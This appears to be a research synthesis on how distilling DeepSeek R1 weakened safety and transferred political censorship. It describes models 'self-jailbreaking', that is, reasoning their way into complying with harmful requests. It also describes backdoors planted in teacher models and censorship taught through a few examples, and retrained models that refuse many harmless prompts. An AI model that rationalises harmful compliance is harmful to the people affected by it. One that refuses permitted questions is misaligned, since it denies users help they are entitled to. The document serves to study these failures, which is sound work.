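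The models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them whether each StrongReject prompt was safe or unsafe, they answered correctly 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they complied with 60 to 95 percent of the requests. In over 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought contained a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. The excuses do not seem to come from the training data, at least for s1.1, whose 1,000 samples contain none of the typical phrases.

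To test whether the excuses had an effect, they took 102 cases from s1.1-7B, stopped the model at the sentence containing the excuse and had it write a different sentence. They then compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) along two directions, one tracking willingness to comply and the other how harmful the request seemed. The original sentences raised the willingness value by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness value by 2.9. The replacements changed them by −0.2 and 0.1, both indistinguishable from zero.

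Self-jailbreaking is only part of the explanation. Yong and Bach found it in 20 to 60 percent of the unsafe responses, depending on the model, and acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain the rest. They also fixed the length of the chain of thought at 500 tokens, which may make models that would have caught the problem later look less safe than they are.

Two other results in the paper suggest that something had changed before the model began reasoning. At the last token of a harmful prompt, before s1.1-7B had written anything, its activations already leaned strongly towards complying, while those of the Qwen instruct model leaned strongly the other way. After s1.1-7B was retrained with safety examples, about 37 percent of its safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking passage, but these excuses no longer led to compliance. So the excuses alone do not determine whether a model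 complies. They seem to work on a model that training has already made more willing to help.

This makes "forgetting" ambiguous. The models could still identify harmful requests but had partly lost the tendency to refuse them. Asking a model whether a request is harmful does not test whether it will refuse.

### What happened when the models skipped their reasoning

A more direct test is to remove the chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues closed it before the model had written anything, so the model went straight to its answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, with the instruct model's score for comparison.

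| Distilled model | Test | Instruct model | Distilled, with reasoning | Distilled, reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | StrongReject | 95.2 | 37.3 | 79.8 |
| OpenThinker-32B | StrongReject | 95.0 | 46.0 | 88.5 |
| s1.1-32B | StrongReject | 95.0 | 49.4 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek 70B | StrongReject | 95.6 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| OpenThinker-7B | WildJailbreak | 10.7 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| OpenThinker-32B | WildJailbreak | 13.3 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
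| s1.1-32B | WildJailbreak | 13.3 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek 70B | WildJailbreak | 19.5 | 28.3 | 89.1 |

On plainly worded requests, every model refused more often without its reasoning. Skipping the reasoning recovered 73 percent of the refusals that OpenThinker-7B had lost in distillation, 87 percent in OpenThinker-32B and 34 percent in s1.1-32B. Without its reasoning, DeepSeek's 70B model refused even more often than before distillation. Removing the chain of thought could not restore refusals that training had erased, so the recovered refusals had survived and the reasoning was bypassing them. The refusals that did not return in the other three models are consistent with forgetting.

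Shortening the reasoning had a smaller effect. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each chain of thought and gave the summary back to the model in place of the original. Refusals on StrongReject rose by between 4 and 19 points in all four models, but no model improved by 3 points or more on WildJailbreak. They also found that the 70B model's reasoning was longer on average where it did worse than Llama than where it did better. This is weak evidence that length causes harm, because refusing takes little reasoning.

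Jiang and colleagues applied the same treatment to all six of DeepSeek's distilled models. With an empty chain of thought, the 1.5B model responded safely to 95.2 percent of StrongReject and each of the others to 99.7 percent. On WildJailbreak the scores ranged from 89.2 to 98.8 percent. Their scoring covers the chain of thought as well as the answer, so deleting the chain removes one way to fail. That explains only part of the improvement, because 36.5 percent of the R1 family's answers to StrongReject had themselves been unsafe. Safety also rose when they did the opposite and forced the models to keep thinking after they tried to stop. The 32B model's score on StrongReject, for example, went from 50.5 to 76.4 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer chain gives the model more chances to reconsider.

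The scores with reasoning skipped suggest that skipping it does more than uncover old safety training. Five of these models had no documented safety training to uncover. The 70B model did, but without reasoning it refused 89.1 percent of WildJailbreak requests, compared with 19.5 percent for the Llama model it came from. Llama's safety training cannot explain the additional refusals, so some of this behaviour probably came from the distillation data.

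One possible source is R1's thought suppression. If DeepSeek's samples included refusals with an empty chain of thought, the distilled models may have learned to treat an empty chain as a cue to refuse. The three models that other developers distilled showed no comparable jump on WildJailbreak, which fits this explanation. But QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning, rose from 10.7 to 59.7 percent, so the effect is not unique to models trained on DeepSeek's samples. Testers can check for this cue by pairing an empty chain of thought with harmless questions, such as XSTest's safe prompts. If the model starts refusing those as well, it is reacting to the empty chain.

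Skipping the reasoning helps explain why safety weakened, but it is a poor fix for anyone who chose the model for its reasoning. Without reasoning, the 70B model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71.6 to 41.2 percent, and the share of prompts on which it followed every formatting instruction fell from 75.6 to 63.2 percent.

### Retraining on safe chains of thought

The main method of restoring safety is to train the distilled model to reason about a harmful request and then refuse it. Developers collect harmful prompts, have a reasoning model write a chain of thought that identifies the problem and ends in a refusal, discard the bad examples, and fine-tune the distilled model on the rest. Three public datasets, all from the first months after R1's release, differ in how they do this.

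| | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 40,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Model that wrote them | DeepSeek's 70B distilled model | R1, told to refuse clear risks | R1, given a written safety policy |
| Filter | All five responses to a prompt judged safe | Explicit refusal required | Top marks from GPT-4o on three criteria |
| Harmless prompts | 55% | None | None |

SafeChain, from Jiang and colleagues, had the smallest effect. It raised the 7B model's share of safe responses on StrongReject from 36.4 to 53.4 percent and the 8B model's from 46.6 to 62.3 percent. This may be partly because its filter kept only prompts that the 70B model had answered safely in all five attempts, which probably left out the difficult ones.

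Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, found it difficult to get usable refusals from R1. When they gave it written safety policies, its reasoning sometimes placed a request in a more permissive category, which avoided the strict rules. They switched to a plain instruction to refuse when the risk was obvious, and used 10,000 direct requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts that clearly called for a refusal. On the StrongReject scale, which runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), the five distilled models from 1.5B to 32B scored between 0.25 and 0.62 before retraining and 0.00 afterward. Under one automated jailbreak method, the 32B model's score fell from 0.73 to 0.27, so its resistance to manipulation improved but remained far from complete.

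In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) kept the written policies and relied on strict selection. They removed duplicates from 530,000 harmful prompts, leaving about 41,000, and had R1 answer each under the policy for its category. GPT-4o then scored every response for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while preserving the mix of categories and sources. Training an 8B model on them took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. The five models trained on this set gained an average of 40 points across four safety tests, and each scored higher than the instruct model of the same family and size.

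Wang and colleagues trained the 7B model separately on each dataset and measured average safety at 93.3 percent with the smaller one, STAR-1, and 70.6 percent with all of SafeChain. A second set of 1,000 samples, made the same way as STAR-1 but scored lower by GPT-4o, gave 83.9 percent. How R1 wrote the examples and how strictly they were selected both seem to matter more than the number of examples.

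The chain of thought in the examples also matters, particularly for small models. When Wang and colleagues trained models on STAR-1's refusals without the reasoning, average safety was 54.1 percent for the 1.5B model, compared with 90.3 percent with the full examples. The figures were 79.2 and 93.3 percent for the 7B model, and 89.5 and 94.6 percent for the 8B model. For ordinary instruct models, refusals without reasoning worked slightly better. Examples seem to work best when they have the same form as the model's normal output.

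### The cost in reasoning ability

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how much a mismatch in form can harm a model's coding ability. They kept SafeChain's prompts but replaced its responses with short, direct ones from GPT-3.5. The 7B model became much safer than with SafeChain, scoring 95.2 percent on StrongReject, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fell from 39.3 to 14.5 percent. With the original SafeChain responses, it scored 39.6 percent.

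The reported losses from training on safe chains of thought are much smaller. The table shows how STAR-1 changed average safety and how each dataset changed average reasoning scores. RealSafe-R1's published averages include TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA scores rose at every model size, and including them makes the loss look smaller, so the last column leaves them out.

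| Distilled model | STAR-1, safety (%) | STAR-1, reasoning (points) | RealSafe-R1, reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 → 90.3 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 → 93.3 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 → 94.6 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 → 95.6 | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 → 96.1 | +1.3 | −1.1 |

The mean loss is 1.1 points for STAR-1 and 0.7 for RealSafe-R1, where the published averages show a gain of 0.8. None of these differences is large compared with the noise. Both averages include AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions. In STAR-1's evaluation, answering two more or two fewer of those questions correctly changes the average by 1.3 points.

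Programming ability declined most consistently. All five RealSafe-R1 models scored lower on LiveCodeBench, by 0.6 to 3.6 points, and four of the five STAR-1 models scored lower on HumanEval, another programming test, by up to 5.5 points. A developer who repairs a model for use in coding should test its programming ability separately.

The larger drawback is that the model now refuses more harmless questions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe the increase as slight, but their results on XSTest do not support that for any model size. XSTest contains both safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The table shows the percentage of each that was fully refused and the gap between the two percentages, which measures how well a model tells safe prompts from unsafe ones.

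| Distilled model | Before: unsafe / safe | After: unsafe / safe | Gap before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.5 / 18.0 | 85.5 / 72.0 | 17.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 35.5 / 8.4 | 98.0 / 88.8 | 27.1 → 9.2 |
| Llama 8B | 24.5 / 6.8 | 87.0 / 35.6 | 17.7 → 51.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.5 / 4.8 | 87.0 / 23.6 | 19.7 → 63.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.5 / 4.8 | 81.0 / 18.8 | 21.7 → 62.2 |

The three larger models became much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, though they also refused four to five times as many harmless prompts. The two smallest models became worse at making this distinction. The 7B model refused nearly everything that sounded dangerous, so its perfect score on StrongReject is weak evidence of good judgement.

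Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the excessive refusals come from having no harmless prompts in the training data. Results with SafeChain, in which more than half the prompts are harmless, support this. In the same test, the 8B model trained on SafeChain refused only 0.4 percent of the safe prompts, down from 6.8 percent, but it refused hardly more of the unsafe ones than before. STAR-1 also caused excessive refusals, so Wang and colleagues tried adding up to 915 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. Averaged over two models, the share of harmless questions that were not refused rose from 68.9 to 78.1 percent, while the safety score fell from 94.0 to 90.3. The mix of harmful and harmless prompts therefore involves a trade-off between safety and excessive refusals, and both figures are needed to judge whether a version has regained its safety.

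These repairs are ordinary fine-tuning, so further fine-tuning can undo them. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that anyone who trains a public model further could compromise its protections. A developer who adapts a repaired model to a new task should repeat the safety tests afterwards, or include some safety examples in the new data, as Yong and Bach did.

### China Unicom's retraining of all seven models

Of these teams, only Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom retrained the full R1 as well as the six distilled models. They built a dataset of about 50,000 samples. Some covered areas such as discrimination and infringement of rights, and the rest were reasoning samples meant to preserve the models' ability. They named their retrained R1 DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a name Huawei later used for a different version.

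They tested the models before and after on CHiSafetyBench. The averages for the seven models are:

| Measure | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in recognising risk | 73.63% | 84.35% | +10.72 |
| Refusals | 60.54% | 68.93% | +8.39 |
| Responsible responses | 53.01% | 67.73% | +14.72 |
| Harmful responses | 2.78% | 1.33% | −1.45 |

The paper's text twice gives the average rise in refusals as 18.39 points, but the correct figure is 8.39. The largest rise for any single model was R1's, at 13.39 points, so the average cannot be higher. Refusals rose by an average of 7.56 points across the six distilled models, and including R1 gives (6 × 7.56 + 13.39) / 7 = 8.39, which matches the difference in the table. The extra 1 is probably a typo, but anyone quoting the figure from the paper's introduction would report more than twice the actual effect.

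The loss in reasoning ability is similar to that with the other datasets. Scores changed by between -3.1 and +1.1 points on mathematics problems and between -1.8 and +5.0 on difficult science questions. Programming scores fell for all seven models, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The safety gains may be partly due to overlap between the dataset and the benchmark, because the dataset covered discrimination and infringement of rights, two of the benchmark's five areas. Results on an unrelated benchmark would show how far the improvement extends.

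Each of the six distilled models improved most on multiple-choice questions about some form of discrimination. R1 improved most on questions about "inciting separatism", where its accuracy rose by 72 points. In Chinese official usage, separatism includes support for the independence of Taiwan, Tibet or Xinjiang. A developer outside China might regard much of that as ordinary political opinion, so a safety dataset can carry political values into a model.

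The 72-point gain measures recognition rather than refusal, so it does not prove that DeepSeek-R1-Safe censors more than R1. It also implies that R1 scored at most 28 percent in this category, which is surprising for a model known for following the official line. Perhaps R1 declined to answer many of these questions and was marked wrong, in which case some of the gain would come from the new version answering multiple-choice questions that R1 had declined. To find out whether the retraining changed R1's political behaviour, a tester would have to ask both versions the same open-ended political questions and compare their answers.

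## Testing whether R1's political censorship passed to the distilled models

Published tests give different results for how much of R1's political censorship reached the distilled models. One team found it in at most 0.3 percent of answers. Another found that a distilled model refused 44 percent of politically sensitive questions, and a third found that a distilled model refused topics in every area of Chinese politics the team listed. The difference matters for decensoring a distilled model, because a test that finds no censorship before the change cannot show that the change removed any.

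### Building a set of questions that only R1 censors

Naseh and colleagues built their set of 10,030 political questions in four steps, which a tester could repeat for another model:

1. **Find the topics.** They collected 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet, using the archive of China Digital Times, a bilingual news organisation that monitors censorship. From these they drew up 96 categories of people, events and subjects.
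2. **Collect questions.** GPT-4o wrote 1,164 of them. The others came from two public collections of about 85 million posts each, from Twitter and Reddit. A series of filters kept only clear English questions about China that contained a sensitive keyword.
3. **Remove harmful questions.** They dropped any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe.
4. **Keep only what R1 censors.** They put the remaining questions to R1 and discarded those it answered properly.

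About 90 percent of the final set came from social media, so most of it is in real users' wording. Step 3 may remove too much. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 also refuses political prompts with negligible malicious intent, and a Llama model that does this would remove legitimate questions.

Because of step 4, R1 censors every question in this set. The set can test whether another model censors the same questions, but not how often R1 censors political questions in general or whether a distilled model censors questions that R1 answers. To measure R1 itself, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each category. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90 percent in 86. Its lowest rate was 67 percent, on the Great Leap Forward.

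### Rates by language and by model

Naseh and colleagues translated the 10,030 questions and had GPT-4.1 judge R1's answers. R1 censored 99.6 percent of its answers in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi, almost always with a stock statement. The three translations can be compared fairly with each other, and the rate is much higher in Chinese than in the other two. The figures don't show that R1 censors more in English than in Chinese, because the English rate results from how the questions were selected.

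DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4 percent of the English questions. It gave 1,296 stock statements and 48 refusals, and most of the refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

The distilled models censored almost nothing:

| Distilled model | Censored, empty chain of thought (%) | Censored after some reasoning (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
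| Qwen 14B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Llama 8B | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 70B | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The highest rate is about 30 of 10,030 answers. For comparison, Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused 13 of the same questions. Unlike R1, the distilled models nearly always wrote some reasoning before they refused or gave a stock statement, though the reasoning was not always coherent.

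### An automated search for refused topics

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, did not start from a list of questions. They wrote a program that searches for the topics a model refuses, including ones a tester would not think to ask about. It works in rounds:

1. The program supplies the opening words of the model's chain of thought, so that the model carries on by listing topics it avoids. The program keeps up to ten of them.
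2. It drops topics that are too similar in meaning to earlier ones.
3. It has the model write six requests for help on each new topic and then respond to them, this time without supplying any of the chain of thought. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half, the program records the topic as refused and can use it to start a later round.

The last step guards against invented topics, since a model pushed to list forbidden topics may make some up. Rager and colleagues checked the method on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose safety training data is public. The method found 30 of the 36 topics that Tulu's developers had trained it to refuse (the paper's abstract says 31), while asking the model directly found 28. The advantage was larger on DeepSeek's 70B distilled model, where direct questions did not reveal the Chinese political topics.

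Rager and colleagues sorted the results into broad groups, twelve of which covered subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Taiwan and Tibet, protests, the political system and Covid-19. The 70B distilled model refused topics in all twelve groups, while Llama-3.3-70B, the model it started from, refused topics in none of them. If the result holds, the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training.

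The search looks for refusals but does not measure how often the model refuses. One refused topic seems to be enough to mark a whole group, so a model with all twelve marks may still answer many questions about Taiwan. Each model also went through its own search, so Llama may have no marks partly because its search never covered some of these topics. Even so, refusals in twelve groups are hard to reconcile with a censorship rate of 0.15 percent.

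### Thought suppression in the distilled models

Rager and colleagues also found thought suppression in the 70B distilled model, and they measured how well an empty chain of thought predicts a refusal. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and non-refusals, 96% of refusals had an empty chain (recall), and 60% of empty chains led to a refusal (precision).

Precision depends on how common refusals are in the test set. If half of the 300 responses were refusals, 144 of those 150 had an empty chain. A precision of 0.60 then implies 240 empty chains altogether, so 96 of the 150 other responses, or 64 percent, had one as well. For a test set in which a share *r* of responses are refusals, the precision would be

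$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.96\,r}{0.96\,r + 0.64\,(1-r)}$$

With refusals at 10 percent, that is only 14 percent. Empty chains therefore help find refusals, but counting them is a poor way to measure how many refusals there are. Rager and colleagues read the other responses and found some short answers to harmless questions and some longer answers that followed the party's official position. The longer answers are also censorship, so an empty chain predicts political censorship better than it predicts refusals.

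In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found the same pattern in three of the Qwen-based distilled models. They gave the models 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party, 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, then searched the answers for refusal phrases.

| Distilled model | Sensitive: refused (%) | Sensitive: empty chain (%) | Harmful: refused (%) | Harmful: empty chain (%) |
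|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 25.0 | 59.8 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.4 | 75.3 | 23.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 43.6 | 74.8 | 25.7 | 2.9 |

All three models refused sensitive prompts more often than harmful ones. Between 95 and 99 percent of the refusals on sensitive prompts had an empty chain of thought, but only 42 to 56 percent of the empty chains came with a refusal phrase. The models tended to refuse questions about historical events and criticism of leaders. On questions that challenged China's sovereignty, they more often skipped their reasoning and gave an answer close to the government's position.

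To test whether the empty chain causes the refusal or both come from the same training, Rager and colleagues forced an empty chain on 100 ordinary questions that the 70B model normally answers. It refused only three, one of them about types of tea. This helps to interpret the earlier result from Zhao and colleagues, in which the same model refused 89 percent of manipulative harmful requests once they removed its reasoning. The model was still responding to the content of the requests, rather than refusing everything that came with an empty chain.

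Rager and colleagues argue that the empty chain nevertheless pushes the model towards refusing. They compared the model's scores (logits) for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of its answer. The difference with an empty chain, divided by the difference with normal reasoning, was 3.43 ± 1.21. A ratio above 1 means a push towards refusal only if "Sorry" scored higher in both conditions. If "Okay" scored higher in both, as one might expect for harmless questions, the same ratio would mean a push away from refusal. The paper gives the ratio but not which word scored higher, so the three refusals in 100 are the clearer evidence.

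### Why the results disagree

The distilled models left their chain of thought empty on 60 to 75 percent of Cyberey and Evans's sensitive prompts. But on Naseh and colleagues' questions, they gave a censored answer with an empty chain of thought at most 0.07 percent of the time.

Random variation in the models' output is unlikely to explain the difference, since both teams set the temperature, which controls how much a model varies its wording, to 0.6. The method of judging is also unlikely to explain much. Naseh and colleagues' published rules count explicit refusals and evasive slogans as censorship, but not partial answers or factual errors. A stricter judge might have caught more biased answers, but even with these rules, Naseh and colleagues would have caught refusals as frequent as the ones Cyberey and Evans report.

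Cyberey and Evans did not screen their prompts for general harm, so some may have been harmful as well as political. This would raise the refusal rate but would not explain the empty chains of thought, which were rare for openly harmful prompts.

The most promising explanation is the way each team opened the model's response. Cyberey and Evans ended their input with the marker that begins the chain of thought, so the model generated the next token itself. If that token was a single line break, the model went on to reason, and if it was a double line break, the model closed the chain at once. DeepSeek recommends including one line break after the marker, which leads the model to reason. Naseh and colleagues don't say which opening they used. If they followed DeepSeek's advice, or used software that did so automatically, they would have prevented thought suppression before the test began.

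The effect could be large, judging by their own experiment on R1. When they supplied the first words of R1's chain of thought, repeating them where necessary, the share of the 10,030 questions that R1 censored fell from 100 percent to 2.14 percent. In 202 of the 215 remaining cases, R1 reasoned first and then refused or gave a stock answer. Nearly all the censorship they found in the distilled models took the same form. Forced reasoning could explain that pattern, but the distilled models may also never have learned thought suppression. Cyberey and Evans's results are evidence against the second explanation for the three models they tested.

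The wording of the prompts may also contribute. R1 showed no censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate the deleted articles instead of answering questions about them. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, also taken from China Digital Times. They used DeepSeek's online service, which blocked four requests and returned nothing for eight. For the other 634, R1 wrote a chain of thought that mentioned the topic. On 72 of the 646 topics (11.1 percent), the answer contained none of the prompt's keywords even though the chain did. This measure understates censorship because it misses answers that repeat the official line while staying on topic. But R1 reasoned about nearly every topic here, while it had skipped its reasoning on all of Naseh and colleagues' questions. How a tester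 reaches the model and phrases the request can evidently change R1's behaviour a great deal, and the same may be true of the distilled models.

Language may have caused the disagreement with Rager and colleagues. Most of the topics in their published list for the 70B model are in Chinese, and their program wrote its requests in Chinese whenever a topic contained Chinese characters, whereas Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled models only in English. However, a small study suggests that Chinese does not always bring more censorship. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in both Chinese and English. A pass required acknowledging Taiwan's self-government, and DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. This evidence is weak, partly because Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, scored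 the answers himself, with a second reviewer for unclear cases. Also, even if only four questions changed result, all in the same direction, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

Numerical precision is another possibility. Rager and colleagues describe the 70B distilled model as stored at 8 bits in one part of their appendix and at 16 bits in another. In the same study, quantizing a decensored model changed its refusals.

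None of these studies settles the question. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* still lists the effect of distillation on refusals as future work. Some later papers cite Naseh and colleagues for the opposite of what they measured. Qiu and colleagues credit them with finding a high censorship rate in the distilled models, and Ko writes that R1's censorship transfers to those models.

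One experiment could resolve much of the disagreement. A tester would ask each distilled model the 10,030 questions in English and Chinese, once with the marker alone and once with the marker and a line break, and have the same judge score every answer. Until someone does this, a low censorship rate means little unless the tester also reports how the responses began.

### How few examples it takes

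Naseh and colleagues also tested whether distillation can transfer censorship. They added up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a public set of 1,000 reasoning samples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture for five passes. They then asked each fine-tuned model 200 Taiwan questions that were not in the training data.

| Censored answers added | Taiwan questions censored (%) |
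|---|---|
| 10 stock statements, chosen at random | 82.0 |
| 10 stock statements, chosen to cover ten subtopics | 84.5 |
| 10 questions, all answered with the same refusal | 98.5 |
| 30 stock statements, chosen at random | 95.5 |

Choosing more varied examples made no clear difference, since the 2.5-point gap is well within the margin of error for 200 questions. The gap of 16.5 ± 5.6 points between the uniform refusals and the random statements is too large for the choice of questions to explain. Naseh and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise.

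As the number of added examples about Taiwan grew, the models also censored more of 200 questions on ten other Chinese political subjects, though the effect was stronger for Taiwan. They increasingly answered biology, chemistry and physics problems without writing a chain of thought. A developer who finds a distilled model skipping its reasoning on science problems might look for the cause in the political examples in its training data.

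Naseh and colleagues conclude that reasoning scores were largely unaffected. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH 500, the six models with added examples scored between 80.0 and 82.8 percent, compared with 84.6 percent for the model without any. Each gap is within the margin of error of nearly 5 points. All six models scored lower, but that could happen if the single comparison model scored high by chance.

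The experiment used a Chinese instruct model, which may have adopted Beijing's position more readily than Llama would. The result shows only that a few examples can be enough to teach a model that position.

### Whether a teacher can pass on a trait without examples

The explanation so far depends on censored answers in DeepSeek's training samples. Those answers would not be necessary if a student model could pick up its teacher's censorship from mathematics and code alone.

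A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Researchers who plant one in a teacher model know exactly what they put there, so they can test whether distillation passes it on. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to refuse any request that contained a rare two-letter string. They then distilled each one into a smaller model of the same family on 3,000 prompts. When none of those prompts contained the string, none of the students acquired the backdoor.

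When 150 of the prompts contained it, the students could learn the backdoor, and often they hardly needed the teacher. Sumit and colleagues checked this by training other students on the same prompts, with human-written answers in place of the teacher's and the refusal on the 150 prompts. They measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate with the exact string minus the average rate with six other strings. A value of 1 means that the model refuses only for the right string, and 0 means that it can't tell the strings apart. These are the results when the string came at the end of the prompt:

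| Student | Distilled from the teacher | Trained without the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama 1B | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 1B | 0.805 | 0.771 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost entirely from the examples. The Qwen student needed the teacher, though most of the benefit came from the teacher's text. A Qwen student trained on this text alone reached 0.398. DeepSeek's distilled models were likewise trained only on written samples. The distilled students also followed their data when it conflicted with the teacher. Gemma teachers often refused when the string appeared in the middle of a prompt, but their students rarely did, because the students had seen it only at the end of prompts.

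This dependence on examples has a known exception, called subliminal learning. As Sumit and colleagues note, Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher can pass on traits through outputs unrelated to those traits when it shares a base model with the student. R1 and the distilled models have different base models, so subliminal learning is unlikely to have passed traits between them. It could have passed traits to R1 itself, which learned partly from text written by other descendants of V3-Base.

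Unlike a rare string, a political subject has a meaning that a model can use to generalise from one question about Taiwan to another. This may help explain why ten examples had a large effect in Naseh and colleagues' experiment, while 60 were too few for Sumit and colleagues' Qwen student. The models also differed in size, so the comparison is loose.

### What the 800,000 samples probably contained

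The distilled models' behaviour suggests that DeepSeek's unpublished samples contained at least some censored answers. Naseh and colleagues print one distilled model's refusal of a Tiananmen question, and it matches R1's standard refusal word for word. The typical refusal that Rager and colleagues report from the 70B model begins with the same sentence. Before distillation, Llama answered questions on these subjects and did not produce a chain of thought, so both the refusals and the empty chains of thought on Chinese political questions most likely came from DeepSeek's samples. DeepSeek's omission of the chain of thought for simple queries such as greetings would not alone teach a model to skip it for questions about Tiananmen.

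The number of such samples is much less certain. Ten examples among about 1,000 are 1 percent, which would be roughly 8,000 of DeepSeek's samples, and 30 would be about 23,000. But Sumit and colleagues cite evidence that the number of examples matters more than their share. If that applies here, a few dozen or a few hundred could have been enough. Either amount would fit among the 178,000 general samples without appearing in DeepSeek's breakdown.

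The answer would also help show where R1's own censorship came from. If the distilled models censor as heavily as Cyberey and Evans found, the samples, which DeepSeek also used to train R1, could account for much of R1's censorship too. If the low rates Naseh and colleagues found hold even when the models are free to skip their reasoning, R1 probably acquired most of its censorship in its last round of reinforcement learning, which the distilled models never went through. V3's rate of 13.4 percent is consistent with either explanation. Some censored answers could have come from the V3 data in the samples, but V3 censors far less than R1, so something after V3 must have made the censorship stronger.

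## Changing R1's political answers by further training

A developer can change R1's political answers without knowing which stage of training produced them. The weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune R1 on examples of the answers they prefer. In February 2025, Perplexity published R1 1776, a version meant to answer the questions that R1 censors. Microsoft followed in April with MAI-DS-R1, which has the same aim but also refuses harmful requests more often. In September, Huawei and Zhejiang University announced a version that avoids politically sensitive subjects more reliably than R1. Nearly all the figures on how well these edits worked come from the companies that made the edits.

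### How Perplexity made R1 1776

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the fullest description of the method:

1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors.
2. Perplexity built a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to recognise text on these topics in several languages.
3. It collected 40,000 prompts that the classifier marked as sensitive with high confidence, leaving out any that contained personal information. According to the programming site FavTutor, it used only prompts that users had agreed to share.
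4. For each prompt, it produced a factual answer with a chain of thought in R1's usual manner.
5. It fine-tuned R1 on these pairs of prompts and answers. eWeek reports that it used NeMo 2.0, Nvidia's training software.

It is unclear whether R1 had censored all 40,000 prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes a classifier that selects prompts by topic alone, but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the prompts had previously drawn censored responses. If Perplexity selected them by topic alone, some of the training used questions that R1 already answered. R1 properly answered about 15 percent of sensitive prompts on Perplexity's own test. At that rate, it would have answered about 6,000 of the 40,000.

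The larger gap is in step 4, because Perplexity has not disclosed where the answers and chains of thought came from, as The Decoder notes. Perplexity described finding accurate, well-reasoned answers as one of its biggest challenges. People, another company's model, or R1 itself under a special prompt may have written them. If another model wrote them, R1 1776 learned its new political answers by distillation and may have picked up that model's slant too.

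The chains of thought may matter as much as the facts in the answers, because R1 usually censors by skipping its reasoning. Let *s* be the share of sensitive questions on which a model skips its reasoning, *c*₀ the share it censors when it skips, and *c*₁ the share it censors when it reasons. The overall censorship rate is then

$$C = s\,c_0 + (1-s)\,c_1$$

On Naseh and colleagues' questions, *s* and *c*₀ were both 1 for R1, and *c*₁ was about 0.02. Training that taught R1 to start reasoning, but taught it no new facts, might therefore remove about 98 percent of the censorship on those questions. It would be useful to compare any decensored version with R1 when R1 is forced to reason, but neither Perplexity nor Microsoft reports that comparison.

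### Perplexity's evaluation

Perplexity put together more than 1,000 test prompts in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely each model was to evade the question or give an "overly sanitized" answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, R1 censored its answers to about 85 percent of the prompts, and R1 1776 censored none. The figure was about 73 percent for DeepSeek-V3, about 5 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 1 percent for o3-mini and zero for GPT-4o.

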